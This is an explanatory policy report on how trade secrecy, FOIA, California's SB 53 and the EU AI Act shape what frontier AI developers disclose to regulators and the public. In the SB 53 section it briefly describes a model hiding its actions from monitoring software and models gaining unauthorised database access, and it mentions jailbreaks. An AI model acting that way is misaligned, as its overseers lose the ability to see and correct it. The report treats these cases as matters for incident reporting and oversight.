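# Trade secrecy and public scrutiny in the oversight of frontier AI

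## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and from whom

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how well a model performs dangerous tasks, how much computing power went into it, and which safeguards work and which have failed. Governments that oversee these companies need much of this information, but the companies guard it because rivals could use it and some of it could help criminals or hostile states. A government can partly solve this problem by receiving the information in confidence, but the public then has to trust an overseer whose evidence it cannot see.

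A test that shows a new model can do something dangerous can also be useful to the developer's rivals. Anthropic faced something close to this in 2026, when the ability at issue was AI research itself. Models that speed up the making of better models could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October investigating. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team had internal performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but not unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

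The public received the estimate but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the assessment before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

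Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 also existed in two versions, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two was plausible. The versions do not contradict each other, but the public one would have left a reader more reassured. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

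There seems to be little reason to give a rival the research data behind the estimate. A regulator deciding whether to act on a warning needs more than the estimate, because the decision depends on whether the evidence supports it. Most members of the public have no use for the raw data, but they do have an interest in knowing that the company's best guess was only just below two.

### Three audiences

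The regulator, vetted outsiders and the public are separate audiences, and information that reaches one of them need not reach another.

Regulators have the force of law behind them, but they are often not the best informed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to file confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but not the underlying test data. An official with only the summary has to trust the company's description. METR, which has no legal powers, saw much more than such a summary at Anthropic.

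Vetted outsiders, such as auditors, evaluators and academic researchers, are people to whom a developer or a government gives conditional access to non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which dealt with an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on a supplementary document with some results of the company's internal monitoring. How much of such material outsiders can pass on depends on the conditions of their access, and the effect on readers varies a great deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers can use that assurance, whereas they learn from the November assessment mainly that the best evidence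 is elsewhere.

Information disclosed to the public also reaches rivals and hostile states, and publication cannot be undone. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have limited resources to look for them. They accept that a government agency or a certified auditor may be a better audience for some purposes. Developers agreed to a similar approach in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to be publicly transparent about their safety work except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and to share more detail with "trusted actors", including their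 home governments.

### What there is to keep secret

Six kinds of information recur in disputes over AI oversight. They differ in who could be harmed by their release and who could be harmed by keeping them secret.

| Information | Whom release could harm | Whom secrecy could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | The developer, if the tests reveal its methods; possible victims, if they show how to misuse the model | Regulators and customers, who cannot judge the risk |
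| Training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) | The developer, whose costs and efficiency rivals could estimate | Regulators, who cannot tell which models a law covers |
| Safety procedures | The developer and the public, where the detail helps an attacker get round a safeguard | Businesses that build on the model; anyone who wants to check the developer's promises |
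| Incident reports | The developer's reputation; people whom the report identifies; users, while a flaw remains open | Other developers and users with the same flaw |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The developer; anyone whom a thief could attack with the model | Researchers who want to study the model in depth |
| The regulator's own rules | The regulator, if the rules show how to evade its checks | Companies that must obey the rules; the public, which cannot tell whether officials follow them |

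Most of these kinds divide further. A capability test yields a headline result ("the model can help with this attack") and many details about how the testers got the model to do it. The case for keeping the details secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the result secret. Bommasani and colleagues similarly hold that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks, but that specific vulnerabilities call for care. They also want the public to know how long outside testers had with a model before release, who paid them and what they were free to disclose, because readers tend to treat any outside test as an assurance of safety.

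Laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, so a company that keeps this figure secret can also keep its other secrets from a regulator. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law and then demands information. But when a company uses a model only in-house, the regulator needs information such as the model's compute and capabilities to establish coverage, and it has no power to demand that information until it has done so.

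The case for secrecy is stronger for model weights. Some developers choose to publish theirs, which lets outside researchers inspect those models more deeply, but a regulator seldom needs a public copy of the weights to do its job. Outsiders do not know, however, how well a company protects its weights. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it was unclear in 2025 whether leading developers had adopted several known protections, such as access controls and insider threat detection.

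US law is particularly strict about secrecy in a regulator's own rules, which belong to no company. Federal agencies must publish their general rules, procedures and statements of policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. An agency that fails to publish such a rule may not enforce it against anyone who lacked actual and timely notice of its terms. That protects the companies bound by the rule better than it protects the public. A company that received a private copy has had notice, so the agency can enforce the rule against it without publishing it, and a federal appeals court has held that judges cannot use FOIA to order an agency to publish a rule in the Federal Register.

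### Four grounds for secrecy

People who want to withhold information tend to call it "sensitive". The word covers at least four grounds for secrecy, which protect different people and stop applying at different times.

Companies keep some information secret because it has commercial value and they don't want rivals to have it. The main category is the trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because the public does not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to guard. Confidential business information is a wider category that covers commercial information a company gives a government and asks it not to publish. The commercial reason for secrecy no longer applies once competitors catch up.

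Secrecy justified by security risk protects third parties whom an attacker might hurt. The justification depends on whether someone could do harm with the information, regardless of its market value or who owns it, and may lapse as soon as the developer fixes the flaw.

A government official formally classifies information by marking it secret under an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Information is not classified merely because it is dangerous or because a company has stamped it secret.

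Governments protect internal deliberation so that officials can give frank advice and change their minds. The protection applies to drafts and discussions that precede a decision. It gives no reason to withhold the decision itself, still less a company's test results that officials considered.

The exception in the Seoul commitments covers both security risk and commercial value in a single clause. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions does not make clear which of the two applies. Information that "could accelerate other AI developers" is worth money to those developers, and it may also be dangerous to spread if faster AI development is itself a risk. If the reason is commercial, the company could release the evidence once rivals had worked it out for themselves. If the reason is safety, the redactions might have to last longer, but the company would also have a strong reason to show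 the evidence to a government that could act on the danger.

Commercial interests and security sometimes conflict over what should be kept secret. A developer that discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, has a commercial reason to keep quiet. But Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on many others, so security requires telling competitors. They recommend giving advance notice to everyone in a position to fix the flaw and disclosing it more widely afterwards. They also observe that computer security experts have little faith in defences that depend on nobody knowing how they work. Keeping the jailbreak secret for commercial reasons would therefore leave people less safe, even though the company might describe its silence as a security measure.

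### What the Freedom of Information Act exempts

Once information reaches a US federal agency, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies. It lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine numbered exemptions. Five provisions matter most for AI oversight:

- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically shields from disclosure.
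- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential or privileged commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else.
- Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain.
- Exemption 7(F) covers law-enforcement records whose release an agency could reasonably expect to endanger someone's life or physical safety.

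*FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*, a guide from the Interior Department's inspector general, gives pre-decision drafts and written legal advice from agency lawyers as examples of what Exemption 5 covers.

Three of the four grounds for secrecy each have an exemption largely to themselves: Exemption 4 covers commercial value, Exemption 1 covers classification and Exemption 5 covers deliberation. The fourth ground, security risk, has no exemption of its own. An agency therefore cannot withhold an unclassified test result merely because it is dangerous, even if it shows how a model can help make a weapon. The agency has to find a statute that shields the result, show that it is confidential commercial information, or bring it under the law-enforcement exemption. This gives officials a reason to call a safety secret a commercial one, whether or not they see it that way.

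The exemptions also have limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It must also release any parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Requesters generally need not explain who they are or why they want a record, and a record that one requester may have is available to all. FOIA makes no provision for vetted outsiders, so an agency that wants to show an outside expert a confidential test result needs some other legal route. However, courts have often held that an agency can share a record with Congress and still refuse it to the public.

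Companies and governments can both claim too much secrecy. A company overclaims when it asserts secrecy over information that does not meet the legal test. A government overclassifies when it marks information as secret even though releasing it would do little or no harm. Overclassification here also covers lesser security labels. The usual check on overclaiming is substantiation, which requires a company to give evidence for its claim. This is of little use against overclassification because the government itself applies the label.

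### What competitors already know

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a developer can publish commercial information its competitors already know with little or no harm to its competitive position, and that the public gains when it does. They think a developer can share sensitive information with the government at little risk, provided the government can keep it secure. They also argue that the industry has not yet reached the point where more transparency requires giving up something else. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness was 47% on risks, 31% on what the companies did about those risks, and 15% on the effects of their models once in use.

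The scores show that companies published little, but not that they could have published more without disadvantage. The test about competitors is sound in principle, but someone has to establish what competitors know. The developer is badly placed to judge this and has a strong incentive to underestimate it. A regulator that receives confidential filings from several developers could compare them, and would sometimes find that all of the developers are keeping the same information secret.

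Bommasani and colleagues also do not think that disclosure is enough by itself. Critics speak of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. A company can also publish statements that its own research contradicts, and Bommasani and colleagues give the oil industry as an example. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. A duty to publish more statements about the climate would not have helped much, because outsiders lacked access to the modelling.

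## When information is a trade secret, and when the state may publish it

If a developer withholds a test result as a trade secret, a court can reject the claim that it is one. Even if the court accepts the claim, it can still let the state publish the result. Trade-secret law mainly protects owners against theft and breaches of confidence. The limits on the state's power to publish a secret come largely from constitutional law.

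### The legal test

US federal law and the laws of nearly all the states define a trade secret in much the same way. The definition has four elements:

- The information is of a kind the law covers. Almost any business, scientific or technical information qualifies.
- Others in the field do not generally know it and could not easily work it out by proper means, which include independent discovery and taking a product apart to see how it works.
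- It has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not have it.
- The owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements.

The definition of a trade secret covers much of what an AI company knows. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists computing resources, research ideas, business strategies and even knowledge of what does not work. The requirement of economic value causes developers the most trouble. A company may lose sales when customers learn that its model is dangerous, but that is different from a rival profiting from the information. Embarrassment alone should not be enough to make information a trade secret.

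**Model weights** qualify as a trade secret if the developer guards them. Their secrecy has commercial value because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. Selling access to the model does not end the secrecy, because customers see the model's answers but not its weights. Developers who publish their weights give up this protection.

**A training method** qualifies as a trade secret if it is specific, unpublished and not already discovered by rivals. "We filter text from the web and then train on human feedback" is too general, because it describes what many developers do. The exact recipe for mixing and ordering the data may be very valuable, but it stops being a secret once enough rivals discover it independently, even if nobody leaks it.

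A trade-secret claim over a dangerous-capability score should usually fail once the model is on sale. A rival can learn from the score how well the model does a task, but not how to build such a model, and can often buy access and run a similar test. The claim is more plausible for an unreleased model, or for a safeguard-free version that outsiders cannot test, because the score might reveal how far ahead the developer is.

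**A safety-testing procedure** may or may not be a trade secret. Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient test that a competitor could copy as soon as it learned the basic idea. The developer could lawfully withhold that whole procedure. Most testing is less unusual, and a company cannot turn a method that everyone uses into a trade secret by declining to describe it.

**The fact that a capability exists** is arguably a trade secret too, but only until the developer announces or sells the capability. Hattingh thinks it could qualify if the company treats it as secret and would lose its lead by disclosing it. A rival that learns something is possible no longer has to take a risk to find out. But a company can often disclose the fact without the explanation, much as METR published its estimate of Anthropic's research speedup without most of the evidence.

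### Judging a secret without seeing it

To challenge a secrecy claim, someone has to argue that the information is common knowledge or has little value to rivals. That is hard to do without seeing the information, and the company can refuse to show it on the ground that doing so would destroy the secret.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found the same "Catch-22" in lawsuits over automated systems. People need evidence to justify a request for access, but the company need not hand over that evidence until they justify the request. The study looked at 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A New Jersey court did grant access in *State v. Pickett* (2021), partly because the defence could point to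 a similar program called FST. Another court had already forced the release of FST's code, and an audit had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

The usual solution is to show the secret to someone who will not pass it on. A judge can read it in private, or order the company to show it to experts who must keep it confidential. This works only if someone has the power to demand the information and the time to examine it.

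A company claiming a trade secret must describe it precisely enough for a court to judge. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, had difficulty doing this in California.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague to follow. It asked the court to block enforcement against it during the case.

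On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique, notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Courts in that part of the country require a company to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field.

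The court therefore left open whether information about training data can be a trade secret. It held only that xAI was unlikely to win on the complaint it had filed. xAI can try again with specifics and could ask the court to seal them.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without going to court, which leaves xAI to explain why its position is different. The point is fair, but its strength depends on how much the law demands. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's summary names only broad groups of sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI posted a similarly broad statement the day after it sued. If such statements satisfy the law, it exposes few secrets and tells the public little, but xAI's claim will become stronger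 if California insists on more.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28. The case before Judge Bernal is on hold and the duty to publish remains in force. In the appeal xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. California answers that xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

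xAI came closer with its speech claim. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, though not a likelihood. He treated the summaries as probable commercial speech, a category that states have more freedom to regulate. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in the appeal, compares the summary to an ingredient label. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

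Speech claims may prove to be a greater obstacle to AI transparency laws than property claims, because a company can object to compelled speech even when the information is not secret. Hattingh had expected speech claims to be the lesser obstacle.

### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. Congress changed the rules on secrecy in 1972 and again in 1978, and the Court reached different results depending on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

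| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes, if it destroyed their value |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

The Court's decision depended on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning one it could fairly rely on when it spent money on the data. The 1972 promise created one. After 1978 Monsanto had no such expectation, because it knew the terms and submitted data anyway in return for permission to sell its products. The Court was also unsympathetic about the earliest data, because it thought a company in a closely regulated industry should have foreseen that Congress might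 one day favour disclosure.

Even for the protected data, the Court did not stop the government from publishing. It set aside a lower court's order blocking the law and left Monsanto to seek compensation, which the government might have to pay. Hattingh is mistaken in writing that the Court struck down part of the law.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in the companies' favour. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them where publication could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. Hattingh explains that, although Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of secrecy from the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

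The Ninth Circuit was less protective in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the ruling that also shaped Judge Bernal's view of xAI's speech claim. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, challenged a 2018 Oregon law that requires manufacturers to report information about their prices. The state publishes the reports without the trade secrets, unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosing them. According to Inverse Condemnation, a property law blog, a district court had ruled that this exception was a taking, although Oregon had never used it to disclose a secret.

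The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision after weighing three factors courts commonly use in takings cases: the company's expectations, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* says PhRMA lost because it challenged the exception as a whole, before Oregon had applied it to anyone. PhRMA could not show that every possible use of the exception would be a taking. A manufacturer whose secret Oregon had published might have a better chance.

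PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. One of its questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen petitions a term. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, takes the request as a sign that the justices are thinking about hearing the case.

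### Can an early exemption tie a later legislature's hands?

Hattingh's main worry is that today's AI laws could make stricter ones harder to pass. In September 2025, bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois would have made frontier developers publish their safety protocols, but with any details removed that they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. California's bill became SB 53. The argument runs as follows:

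1. A trade secret is property, so a state that destroys it by publication may owe compensation.
2. Whether the state owes anything depends largely on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy.
3. A company can gain such an expectation from legal custom, without an explicit promise.
4. Laws that let companies withhold every trade secret, however much it matters to safety, help to create that custom.
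5. A later law that requires publication will therefore be more open to challenge.

Nobody in these disputes seriously contests that trade secrets can be property, since *Monsanto* settled the point. It is less settled how much a company's expectations matter. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Oregon drug case, draws on one judge's separate opinion in *Philip Morris* to argue that forced disclosure destroys the whole value of a secret and should count as a taking almost automatically. If the Supreme Court agreed, it would hardly matter what early AI laws had led companies to expect. But the argument is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, where the Court found a taking for data from only one period, even though publication would have destroyed the secrecy of the data from every period.

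The step from custom to expectation is the weakest. It depends heavily on *Philip Morris*, which other appeals courts need not follow and which concerned an industry with a very long history of keeping its ingredients secret. Frontier AI has no comparable history. *Monsanto*'s treatment of the pre-1972 data also counts against the idea that a company gains rights from a law's silence. xAI cites the case as proof that companies in regulated industries can reasonably expect secrecy. That is true of the data covered by the promise, but for the pre-1972 data the Court treated regulation as a reason for the company not to expect secrecy.

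An exemption in one law also does not guarantee an exemption in the next. Congress ended Monsanto's protection for new data by changing the terms, and a state could do the same for future AI models. Any expectation of confidentiality would then mostly protect information that developers produced while the exemption was in force. Much of that information would soon be out of date, though a good training method can stay useful across several models. AB 2013 is more vulnerable on this point than a law covering only future systems would be, because it also covers systems that companies released before it was passed.

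The best support for Hattingh comes from the Oregon case. Judge Bea, who dissented in part, agreed that the property claim failed because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. According to PhRMA's (2026) summary of the ruling, filed with the Supreme Court, Bea thought the exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection. Such an exception can therefore help a state that has one, but its absence doesn't mean that a state has given companies a right to secrecy.

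Hattingh probably overstates how much an unqualified exemption would bind later legislatures, but the proposed remedy is sensible. It would bar companies from withholding trade secrets that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and would let the state contest redactions. Writing this exception into a law from the start is easy and deprives developers of an argument they would otherwise be sure to make.

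Developers reply that disclosure would harm them. In its brief, xAI says that revealing how it gathers data and trains its models would hand its advantage to rivals and weaken the incentive to develop new methods. This argument is serious where a competitor could copy in weeks what took years to develop. It is much weaker for a finding that a model is dangerous, since companies do not invest in order to own such findings. But a company that must publish every alarming result has a reason to run fewer tests, unless the law also requires the testing.

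Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that exposing trade secrets can discourage innovation, but they would weigh this against the improvements that others could build on the disclosed information. They also argue that companies' secrecy claims should not be taken at face value, because secrecy can hide poor decisions as well as protect good ideas. They propose giving different audiences different information. This reduces the danger of leaks to rivals but does not remove it, because others can ask a regulator for the secrets it holds.

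### What a federal agency can withhold

The Freedom of Information Act applies a narrower definition of a trade secret than commercial law does. Since *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington has limited the term to things like formulas and processes used to make a product. A capability score would not fit that definition, but the Act's Exemption 4 also covers confidential commercial information, a category the Supreme Court greatly expanded in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

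The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps a year. Under the test that most courts then used, information that companies had to submit was confidential mainly if its release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

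An AI developer that gives an agency a dangerous-capability score no longer has to show that rivals would use the score to do it substantial harm. It can instead point to its own practice of keeping such scores private and to the agency's promise to do the same. Federal energy regulators have also relied on the ruling.

Congress's 2016 rule that an agency must foresee harm before it withholds a record may narrow the exemption again. The rule did not govern *Argus Leader* because the newspaper made its request in 2011. Courts have since disagreed about what counts as harm. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal judge in California treated the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself, which means the rule adds almost nothing to the exemption. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York required the agency to show that release would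 foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests, and the agency did so.

Agencies may be able to avoid the requirement to show harm, because it does not apply where another law forbids disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has read it as covering at least everything in Exemption 4. An agency can therefore argue that the Act always forbids disclosing Exemption 4 information, so the agency never has to show harm.

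If courts reject that argument and follow *Seife*, whether an agency can withhold a capability score may depend on when someone requests it. Before a model's release, the agency could plausibly say that the score would help rivals judge the developer's progress. After release, rivals can buy access and test the model themselves, so the agency would have a harder time explaining how disclosure would cause harm.

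## Laws that send information to regulators in confidence

A legislature can decide in advance which of a developer's filings stay secret, so that agencies and courts don't have to argue over each one when somebody requests it. California did this in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish some documents and file others through confidential reporting, a legal duty to give information to a regulator that is either barred from publishing it or not required to.

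According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise. It also gives government bodies ways to verify developers' claims, though how much officials can verify depends on the information they receive.

### An incident report in California

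Suppose a model that a company uses internally begins to hide its actions from the company's monitoring software, and engineers discover this on June 1. The company first has to decide whether it has a "critical safety incident" on its hands. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
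- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

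The model in the example fits the fourth description, but only if its deception shows that catastrophic risk has risen, and the company makes that judgment first. The other three descriptions require actual harm. Lawmakers narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, if a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and many such cases would probably fall outside the definition too.

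If the incident qualifies, the company has 15 days from discovery to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. In the example, the deadline is June 16. The duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. A company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

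The report can be very short. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require logs, test results or an account of what the company did next. A company that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

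OES must review every report from a developer. OES or the state's Attorney General may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still send the report despite those risks.

SB 53 exempts the report from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, so members of the public cannot use that act to get it. The exemption only frees OES from having to release the report, but SB 53 also lists the bodies that may receive a copy, and the public is not among them. The state exemption does not bind federal agencies. If OES sends the report to one, FOIA governs that copy, and the agency needs a federal ground for withholding it, most likely Exemption 4.

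California may find it difficult to withdraw its assurance of confidentiality for reports that developers have already filed. In *Monsanto*, a statute's promise of secrecy gave the company an expectation it could rely on. The OES reporting portal on the page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites developers to submit reports "confidentially", so they could make a similar argument about any trade secret in their reports.

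The public's main source of information about incidents will be an annual report from OES to the Legislature and Governor. The State of California's listing *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date, a year after the law took effect. OES must combine the incidents, remove names and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This will be hard to do well because the industry is so small. If only two or three companies report incidents, a description detailed enough to be useful to other developers may identify the company involved.

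### An internal risk assessment in California

Companies often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before selling it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to assess the catastrophic risks of this internal use and to send OES a summary of any assessment. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give OES in writing.

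An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opposition concerns. OES now receives only a summary, which does not have to include the test data that would let officials check it.

The law protects these summaries more tightly than incident reports. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public-records exemption also applies. The clause letting OES share incident reports with the Legislature and the federal government omits the summaries. California may therefore hold an early warning about a model no customer has used yet and have no express authority to pass it to the federal officials best placed to act. Some employees could still report the danger themselves. According to the official digest in CalMatters'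 *SB 53* (2025), developers may not use a contract to stop covered employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, but lawmakers removed contractors from it.

OES could also stop receiving incident reports. It may designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require any report to California. The state could still punish a developer that breached the federal standard, but it might have to learn of the breach from federal authorities.

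### What a developer may redact

The documents that SB 53 makes developers publish include a safety framework, which explains how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model. Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, is lawful under these conditions:

- **Grounds.** The redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes: to protect the developer's trade secrets or its cybersecurity, to protect public safety or US national security, or to obey a federal or state law.
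- **Justification.** The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit.
- **Retention.** The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The first ground covers trade secrets but not the wider class of confidential business information, so a company should not redact a passage merely because it is commercial and private. The word "necessary" also limits what a company can redact.

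However, the clause does not require the developer to send the unredacted text to anyone. OES sees the same blacked-out page as everybody else, and the developer decides in the first instance whether its own redaction was necessary. The Attorney General enforces the Act and could presumably demand the retained text in an investigation, though someone would first have to suspect that it was worth reading. (Other industries have more developed ways of challenging such claims, which a later section covers.)

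### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials access to much more information than California's law does. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep a technical file on the model, including its training compute and test results, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

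Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the technical file and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

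The duties on developers and the rules on confidentiality have applied since August 2, 2025. The powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines have applied since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the detail about what to file is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, though it can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would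 change that judgment. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

The AI Office receives this report unredacted, unless a national security law that applies to the developer requires redactions. A US developer therefore cannot withhold a trade secret from the Office, but a US classification order could prevent the developer from sharing a test result.

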